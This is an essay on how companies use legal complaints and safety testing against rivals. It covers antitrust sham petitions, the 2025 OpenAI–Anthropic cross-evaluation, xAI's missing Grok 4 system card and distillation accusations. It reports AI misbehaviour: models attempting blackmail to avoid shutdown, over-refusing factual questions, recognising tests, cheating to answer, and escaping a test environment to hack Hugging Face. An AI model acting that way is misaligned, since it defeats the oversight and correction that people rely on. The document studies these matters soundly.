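Companies can also use competition law against a competitor that has done nothing wrong. The economists William Baumol and Janusz Ordover warned in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (1985) that companies could use laws meant to protect competition to suppress it. A company that is losing customers to a better or cheaper product has a strong incentive to call its competitor's success unfair. Even a weak case can take up the time of the competitor's managers and lawyers, and in the US a successful private plaintiff receives three times its losses.

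An authority can therefore learn very little from a complaint alone. A price-comparison site loses visitors whether Google unfairly demotes it or builds a better service, so it may complain in either case. The authority needs evidence that differs between the two cases, such as how Google ranked its own service compared with similar ones.

When two competitors plan to merge or work together, a complaint from a third may be a sign that the deal would increase competition. In the 1980s Ford and Chrysler opposed a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota. If the venture had been likely to push up car prices, Ford and Chrysler could have raised their own prices and profited. Their opposition suggests they expected tougher competition. This reasoning fails when the partners could cut their competitors off from something essential, such as parts or customers, so an authority still has to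 investigate.

### Why US law protects self-serving complaints

US antitrust law gives companies broad freedom to seek government action against their competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign that railroads had run to win laws against competing trucking companies. The railroads had made the material look as if it came from independent groups. The Court still held that the campaign did not violate antitrust law, because people have a right to petition their government, even for selfish reasons. It later extended this protection to complaints to courts and agencies.

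The protection does not cover a "sham". In *Professional Real Estate Investors* (1993), the Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win. Second, the company must be trying to hurt its competitor through the legal process itself, such as its cost and delay, and not through the result. A court considers the company's motive only if the lawsuit meets the first condition.

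This makes the sham exception narrow. A drug company could file a petition purely to gain five months of sales, but if it has one reasonable scientific argument, it will probably keep its protection. Courts have good reason to be cautious, since they might otherwise punish companies for useful complaints made from selfish motives, such as the complaints about Google. But this caution also means the exception can't do much about strategic complaints.

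Such a campaign can last for years. According to the FTC, the drug company ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to delay generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. The FDA rejected its arguments in 2012 and approved generic versions the same day. The FTC sued in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that ViroPharma was breaking the law or about to. The courts never decided whether the submissions were a sham.

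### What a baseless complaint is worth

Suppose a company knows that its complaint will fail. It still profits from filing if

bT > C,

where b is what it gains from each day that the complaint holds up its competitor, T is the number of days until a decision, and C is the cost of complaining, including any penalty. The three systems differ in all of these quantities, and also in how easily someone can expose a bad complaint.

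| | What filing does to the competitor | Time to a decision | Who can examine the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA petition | Could hold up approval; since 2007, only if public health requires it | Up to 150 days | The FDA, but not the petitioner |
| Bid protest | Usually stops the contract | Up to 100 days | GAO, and approved lawyers and consultants for the protester |
| EU competition complaint | Nothing until the Commission acts | Over seven years for Google Shopping, before appeals | The Commission, with limited access for complainants |

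Companies abuse FDA petitions more than bid protests, even though filing a bid protest usually stops the competitor's work. One difference is that the brand-name drug company in the earlier example gains $2 million a day, far more than most losing bidders could. Another is that GAO can dismiss a weak protest within weeks, and a protester's lawyers can read the records and drop a claim that turns out to be wrong.

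A baseless protest can be profitable even if GAO dismisses it quickly. A contractor that makes $50,000 a day from its old contract would still profit from a hopeless protest that lasted 23 days and cost $200,000. Contractors may hold back because the agency they would be accusing is also a customer they hope to sell to again. One of GAO's proposals to Congress was more direct. It would let the Defense Department take back profit from an incumbent whose protest GAO dismissed as baseless or defective. This would reduce what these incumbents gain from protesting without affecting other protesters.

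The European system gives companies little reason to file a complaint just to delay a competitor, because Google could carry on as before while the Commission investigated. But this also lets a competitor that is breaking the law carry on, possibly for years.

An authority that received complaints about AI models would face the same choice. Automatically suspending a model's release after a complaint could give a competitor months of sales from a false one, but waiting until the investigation ended could leave a dangerous model in use all that time. The rule that Congress wrote for generic drugs in 2007 offers a compromise, which lets the regulator impose a delay only after deciding for itself that public safety requires one. To make that decision quickly, an AI regulator would need staff who could read a company's test results and judge whether the complaint was plausible.

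## What can an AI company find out about a rival's safety?

An AI company that suspects a competitor of carelessness has to rely on what the competitor publishes and sells, and on what former employees are willing to tell it. It has no right to read the competitor's confidential records. By contrast, when a losing bidder protests a government contract, its lawyers may get to read the agency's confidential records.

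### From published documents to former employees

Published documents are the easiest to examine. In its system card for the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 51% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and o4-mini to 79%. Anthropic included sections on blackmail, subtle sabotage and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong) in its system card for the Claude 4 models. Any competitor could read and quote these system cards. It could also notice when a system card is missing, as competitors did with xAI's Grok 4. But it couldn't tell from a system card that the company had run a test badly and reported a reassuring number.

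A competitor's researchers can also use the public product to see whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions or explains how to make a weapon. They see the model and its filters working together, so they may not learn how the model would behave if somebody got past the filters. They also have no special advantage over other outside testers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, presents an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether the refusals hold up against common tricks.

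A model's programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send it requests automatically, which makes large experiments possible. In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It looked for models that helped users do harm, and for models that pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

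Large experiments matter because some failures are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Running 30,000 conversations raises the chance to 95%. At 50 cents each, those would cost $15,000, which a frontier lab can afford much more easily than a curious customer can.

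API tests can still miss a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Testers look for this partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, but companies often withhold the full version. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models, but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. A competitor is unlikely to get more access than a government institute.

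Rivals also have trouble getting realistic test material. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that prompts written for testing can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. A company can instead study real conversations with its own model, but its competitors can't, so Sheahan and Carroll asked whether public chat data could replace those conversations.

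Some companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A competitor can then run the model on its own computers without permission and find out how little extra training it takes to remove the safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with "no company involvement", while METR evaluated models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers.

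Dario Amodei has argued that downloadable models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But the inability to revoke access also protects critics, since DeepSeek can't cut off a competitor that has already downloaded its model. Anyone who doubts the competitor's results can repeat the test on the same file. The file doesn't show whether DeepSeek looked for the problems a competitor finds before it released the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so competitors can't examine those models in this way.

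Former employees can reveal things that no product test would, such as a manager cutting a safety evaluation short to meet a launch date. But their knowledge goes out of date, and outsiders usually can't check it. They may also have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree in writing not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A company that hires a rival's former employees could be sued over trade secrets if it publishes what they know. Their experience may be more useful for suggesting what to test, because the company could then use the rival's API to produce evidence that other people can check.

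### Failures that stay inside the company

Testing a finished model gives only indirect evidence about its training. If a company rewards a model during training whenever its written reasoning looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better. A competitor that later tests the model might see only that its reasoning looks harmless.

Companies also use models internally before they release them, and they test some with the safeguards removed. In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to stay in an isolated test environment got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the models were loose for several days before OpenAI realised. A competitor with an ordinary API account had little chance of noticing when OpenAI's own staff hadn't. The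 major labs reported that summer's incidents themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Security is just as hard to judge from outside. An intruder might use an engineer's reused password to copy a company's most powerful unreleased model, and the public product would work as before. A competitor couldn't lawfully break in to check. It could test some of the company's monitoring by sending suspicious requests and seeing whether the company closes its account, but it wouldn't learn whether anyone monitors the AI agents the company uses for its own research.

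Competitors are therefore much better placed to criticise a released model's behaviour than its developer's conduct. An attack on a rival's training, security or internal monitoring usually depends on a leak, a former employee or an admission by the rival.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with somewhat better access than an ordinary customer gets. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results on 27 August.

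OpenAI tested whether models obeyed their developer's instructions over a user's, whether they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), how often they made things up, and whether they schemed. Anthropic concentrated on how models behaved in long simulated situations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, agents built from Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model might choose to do something harmful, such as leaking documents. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns in each.

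| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini overall |
| Factual questions without web browsing | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more false statements |
| Simulated requests for help with drugs, bioweapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
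| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model attempted it in some scenarios |
| Inappropriate refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |

The results on factual questions could have supported an attack by either company. On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but the Claude models declined to answer many more questions. The figures in o3's system card amount to 49 right answers and 51 wrong ones per 100 questions. A model that refused 70 of those questions and was equally accurate on the rest would get about 15 right and 15 wrong. On those numbers, Anthropic could truthfully advertise that OpenAI's model made more than three times as many false statements, and OpenAI could truthfully reply that Claude gave less than a third as many correct answers.

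Neither advertisement would mention the reassuring fact that the models do extremely well on these questions when they can browse the web. OpenAI did mention this in its report, and also broke the results down by subject. Both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and got only a quarter of those it answered right.

Neither company used the exercise to attack the other. OpenAI ranked the Claude models first at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects. It also said it was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, though it had some concern about misuse and sycophancy in all except o3.

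Both companies also explained how their tests might have been unfair. OpenAI reused some prompts designed to defeat its own models, so its tests might have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Its automatic grader also made mistakes, particularly with the Claude models. In one test, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. The grader marked Opus 4's answer as a failure, even though Opus 4 had suggested lawful criteria, such as credit history and references, and explained the law against discrimination.

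Anthropic had a similar problem, since it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results. Most of its tests also used a text format that OpenAI does not recommend for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. A company knows how to get the best out of its own model, and an outsider may mistake a poor setup for a dangerous model. In another of OpenAI's tests, models had to tutor maths without giving away the answers. GPT-4.1 did much better when the testers put its instructions in a special developer message, a feature that Claude lacks. A company that wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have left out the developer message without saying so.

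### What the extra access was worth

Anthropic could see what OpenAI's models would do when a user asked for help with a bioweapon, because some of the safeguards outside the models had been relaxed. A filter might have blocked the same request from an ordinary customer, who might have lost the account after a few more attempts. The models' own responses matter because someone may eventually find a way past the filter.

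OpenAI could likewise test Claude's trained-in resistance to jailbreaks with less interference from Anthropic's other defences. Anthropic had also examined areas that OpenAI's research had not emphasised, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI said this gave it more confidence in how its models behaved in unusual situations. A lab that was only an ordinary customer wouldn't normally get another lab's test results on its own products. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said there are too many possible test scenarios for one research team to explore.

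But much of what OpenAI learned about Claude didn't require special access. Any company could have asked Claude factual questions through the public API and counted the refusals. Neither company examined the other's training, security or internal use of AI, or tested a model before release. TechBriefly notes that GPT-5 was absent because it hadn't come out yet. OpenAI launched it in early August and had replaced the models behind ChatGPT by the time customers could read the results.

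The companies came close to a second round of testing. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September 2026. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news flash based on that report, gives the proposed terms. A legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models and barred it from keeping the other's data. The deal excluded unreleased models, so it would not have closed the biggest gap from 2025.

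*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that lawyers for both companies discussed a testing agreement, which reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles, distillation and liability. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and a tester collects thousands of answers that it could use this way. As for liability, if a competitor warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company sells the model anyway, the warning would be excellent evidence for an injured customer's lawyers.

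This second obstacle would make a company's lawyers most nervous about the tests most likely to find something serious. In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). No second exchange of test results appears to have followed by early December.

### Access at the other company's pleasure

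In early August 2025, after the joint tests but before the two companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools in the run-up to GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. Anthropic made an exception for benchmarking and safety review (also mentioned in SQ Magazine). Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

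Anthropic's standard terms did not oblige it to make that exception. The 2025 versions barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule for its Gemini API. OpenAI's terms for ordinary users also prohibited bypassing its safety measures, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. The three companies did not ban competitors' safety tests outright, but they gave competitors no right to run them.

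People could easily disagree about what these rules allow. Suppose Google finds that a certain trick makes Claude reveal dangerous information, tries the trick on Gemini, and fixes the same weakness there. Google has done useful safety work, but it has also used Claude to improve a competing product.

Companies have a legitimate reason for such rules, since a competitor could copy a model while claiming to test it. But the power to close a critic's account can discourage criticism even if the company never uses it. A competitor that relies on access for its own benchmarking may decide not to publish a result that would embarrass the company. It could ask an independent tester to run the experiment instead, but that tester may need the same company's cooperation for its next project.

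### Google's Project Zero

Software companies have more experience looking for faults in each other's products. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of security researchers who look for serious flaws in widely used software, including software made by Microsoft, Apple and Google itself. When they find a flaw, they tell the company privately. The company then has 90 days to fix it before Project Zero publishes the technical details, whether or not a fix is ready.

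The deadline soon led to a quarrel. On 11 January 2015, Google published details of a flaw in Windows 8.1 two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers could suffer as a result. Microsoft had a point, because attackers could read the details too, though Google could answer that a deadline puts little pressure on vendors if they can extend it just by asking.

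Google changed the policy the next month. It allowed up to 14 extra days if a company had already scheduled a fix, and it stopped publishing on weekends and US public holidays. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default, even if the fix came early. The following year it added 30 days after a timely fix, to give users time to install it before attackers could study the details. In July 2025 it started a trial of publicly naming the affected company and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

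Companies fix most of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reports to them. It reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. By early 2022 companies had fixed 351 of them (93%), declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Over the whole 2019 to 2021 period, Microsoft took 83 days on average, Apple 69 and Google 44. These are Google's own figures and they make Google look good, but the team publishes its reports with dates, so Microsoft or Apple could check them. The figures don't show how long companies would have taken without a deadline.

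Project Zero also has advantages over an AI company that tests a competitor's model. Its researchers can run Windows on their own machines, and Microsoft can't switch off their copy if it dislikes a report. Google also benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, since people use Chrome and Gmail on Windows. An AI company benefits less directly when a competitor's model becomes safer, and may prefer to have something to criticise.

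### Why carelessness is harder to prove

A security researcher can send Microsoft a short program that takes control of a Windows computer. Microsoft's engineers can run it to confirm that the flaw is real, and run it again after the fix to confirm that the program no longer works, so nobody needs to trust the researcher's motives.

A jailbreak is the closest equivalent for an AI model, but the evidence is less clear-cut. The same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a tester has to report a rate. If the developer reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 30 in 100 to 2 in 100, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether it is fixed. A slightly different wording might still work every time. The developer may also have replaced the model before a 90-day deadline runs out.

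Careless safety work is harder to prove than a jailbreak. Suppose two companies skip the same test before releasing a model, and only one of the models has the problem the test would have caught. A competitor with API access would find fault only with that model's developer, although both companies were equally careless. A third company might test thoroughly and still miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. A model's bad behaviour is therefore a reason to ask how its developer tested it, and answering that question takes internal records that show when the company ran each test, who saw the results, and whether managers released the model anyway.

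Even with those records, the accuser would need a standard to judge them by. Microsoft accepts that a stranger shouldn't be able to take over a Windows computer, but AI companies have not agreed on how much testing is enough. A company's own safety framework can supply the standard, but only if its promises are precise. If the company has promised only "appropriate" testing, its competitors couldn't show that it broke that promise, even with every record it has.

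## What have AI companies' attacks on each other revealed?

In July 2025 xAI released its most powerful model, Grok 4, without a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to be open about what its models could do and how it assessed their risks. This made xAI easy for competitors to criticize, because they could see the card was missing without access to internal records and could judge the company by its own promise.

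### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after the version of Grok then running on X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk and his team didn't mention the posts in their hour-long presentation, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). By 12 July, Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, had complained that Grok 4 didn't come with a model card.

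Researchers at two competing labs then made the same complaint on X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, said he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, but wrote that xAI had released no information about safety tests, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He admitted that OpenAI and Google "have issues", since both had released models before their system cards. But he said that they at least did something to assess safety before release and wrote down what they found, while "xAI does not", as quoted by Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*.

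The complaint about the missing card was true, and anyone could check it in minutes. Marks's last remark went further, because a company can test a model without publishing the results. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed. Marks had better evidence for another complaint, that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI admitted this and changed the model's instructions.

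xAI published a card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model answered no more than 1% of a set of harmful requests when its safeguards were on, even when testers added standard jailbreaks. With the safeguards off, it got 60% to 71% of the questions right on a virology test, against 22% for human experts. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern, which its customers might have liked to know in July.

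The card gave no dates for the tests, so it couldn't settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) did state that the company had tested that model before release.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by the independent watchdog AI Lab Watch, makes further criticisms. It reports that about a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still complied with a plainly worded request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it refused soon afterwards. The card's first version described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Grok 4 without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models might. xAI deleted that passage within two days without changing the card's date.

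Publishing the card made further checks possible. On the same day, xAI published a safety framework that allowed it to release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 scored 43%. A later addition to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the next model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the score wasn't a serious concern for a coding model. Without the framework and the new model's card, outsiders couldn't have known that xAI had exceeded its own limit.

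It isn't clear how much credit the two researchers deserve for this, since journalists were also asking and xAI was already three months late with the framework. But xAI was still publishing refusal tests in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), although it later described the main purpose of its Grok 4.5 card as detailing the model's capabilities.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic's attack in February 2026 reached a much larger audience but contained much less information. Anthropic ran several commercials around the Super Bowl, with headlines such as "Deception" and "Betrayal" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials depicted a chatbot interrupting an intimate conversation with an insensitive advertisement, according to *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

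The commercials didn't name OpenAI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on television that they weren't about any other company. But OpenAI was then testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) called the commercials an obvious jab at OpenAI's plans.

The first half of the slogan was true, but OpenAI had already said so. The dispute was over what the advertisements would look like. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out exactly what the commercials showed. If so, the commercials misrepresented OpenAI's stated plans. They could still prove right about where advertising in chatbots leads, but nobody could test that in February. Altman also attacked Anthropic in return, saying it "serves an expensive product to rich people", which has little to do with safety.

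The quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI over advertising produced two public promises. Anthropic promised to keep sponsored links out of Claude, and Altman said OpenAI would never run the kind of ads Anthropic had depicted. Users can see whether either company breaks its promise. The quarrel also attracted hoaxes, including a fake website with an invented news story about last-minute changes to OpenAI's commercial.

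### Amodei's memo about the Pentagon contract

Dario Amodei's leaked memo mixed a technical argument with accusations about people's motives. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon on Friday 27 February 2026. The contract let the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI added technical safeguards. In the memo, which he sent to his staff within hours of the announcement, Amodei called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

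He had no measurements behind those percentages, but he gave reasons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he argued that a model can't tell whether a person will review its decision before a weapon fires, or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans. A user can often get past its refusals just by lying about the data. An outside expert could assess this argument without seeing the contract, because a model generally has to rely on what its users tell it about their purposes.

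The memo also contained a detail that few people outside the negotiations could have known. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He thought this was the use Anthropic feared most. An outsider couldn't confirm his account without help from the Pentagon.

OpenAI changed its contract on 2 March. The new wording prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data, and Altman said it also excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). He admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The change suggests that the gap Amodei had worried about was real. Lawyers still saw a gap, because a ban on "deliberate" surveillance might allow the government to collect Americans' data incidentally.

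But Amodei's memo attacking the contract probably didn't cause OpenAI to change it. The Information published the memo on Wednesday, two days after OpenAI had revised the contract in response to complaints from its own employees and the public.

The accusations about motives were less well supported. Amodei wrote that Altman was trying to make it easier for the government to punish Anthropic, that Altman had told "straight up lies", and that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company hadn't donated to Donald Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a group supporting Trump, but the donation doesn't show why the Pentagon acted as it did. An OpenAI official said the company was trying to get the "supply chain risk" label removed from Anthropic, which doesn't fit well with Amodei's first accusation.

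Amodei also called OpenAI's employees "gullible", although many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday he apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". This left unclear which of the memo's claims he still stood by.

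### OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic's governance

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised Anthropic's governance as untested. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects some of its directors and is supposed to help the company put safety ahead of profit.

Others had already raised this problem. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Days before Achiam's post, Gioino (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper that questioned whether Anthropic's safety mission could survive pressure from investors.

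Anthropic could point to its 14 April announcement that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, thought this only partly fulfilled Anthropic's promise that the Trust would elect a majority. Even keeping that promise in full wouldn't have answered Achiam's objection, because the directors would be tested when they had to refuse investors something valuable. Achiam was right that the system was untested, but that doesn't mean it would fail.

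OpenAI's governance had already faced such a test in November 2023, when its board tried to remove Altman and he was soon back in charge. Achiam's criticism of Anthropic was fair, but his readers had at least as much reason to ask how much power OpenAI's board had.

### Claims that Chinese companies copied American models

American companies have also accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using new methods to hide its distillation.

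Anthropic gave many more details on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details were new and specific, but outsiders couldn't check them because they came from Anthropic's private logs.

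In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. A Chinese industry expert told the state-run Global Times that American companies were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July researchers objected that US officials had shown no evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was copied (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Beijing then accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

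On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named in February. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry replied that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

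The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, though how much depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence or relied on the companies' logs. The published figures show how often the accused companies queried a model, but not how much their own models learned from the answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the advisory measured distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

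Anthropic attached a safety claim to its accusation. It wrote in February that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and a few lines later that they were "unlikely to retain" them. The second claim is a reasonable prediction, since a company that copies Claude's coding skills has little need to copy its refusals. But Anthropic published no safety tests of the three companies' models with the accusation. It also used the accusation to argue for restrictions on advanced chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

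The safety claim changed when the White House took it up in April. Anthropic had warned about bioweapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

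The clearest practical result was better protection for the American companies' own products. Anthropic tightened its controls and reported in October that distillers could now collect 90% to 99% less data. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Did Anthropic sell Mythos through fear?

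In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. That month Altman accused Anthropic of marketing Mythos through fear. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

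Altman's charge raises the questions of whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger and whether it did so to sell its product. Tests can help answer the first, and the evidence since April mostly favours Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and the total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many of them older tools would have found.

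Tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, provide evidence from people with less reason to promote Claude. In August Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, in cyber defence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3 and described it on 17 September as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks.

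These tests didn't measure Mythos itself, but they make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger. So does the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models.

None of this shows why Anthropic issued its warning. A company that feared its model would restrict access and warn the public, but a company that wanted its model to sound impressive might do the same. Anthropic may have had both motives, since a true warning can also help promote the model.

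### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In September, Anthropic criticized GLM-5.3's safeguards. When Z.ai announced the model, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai had also delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

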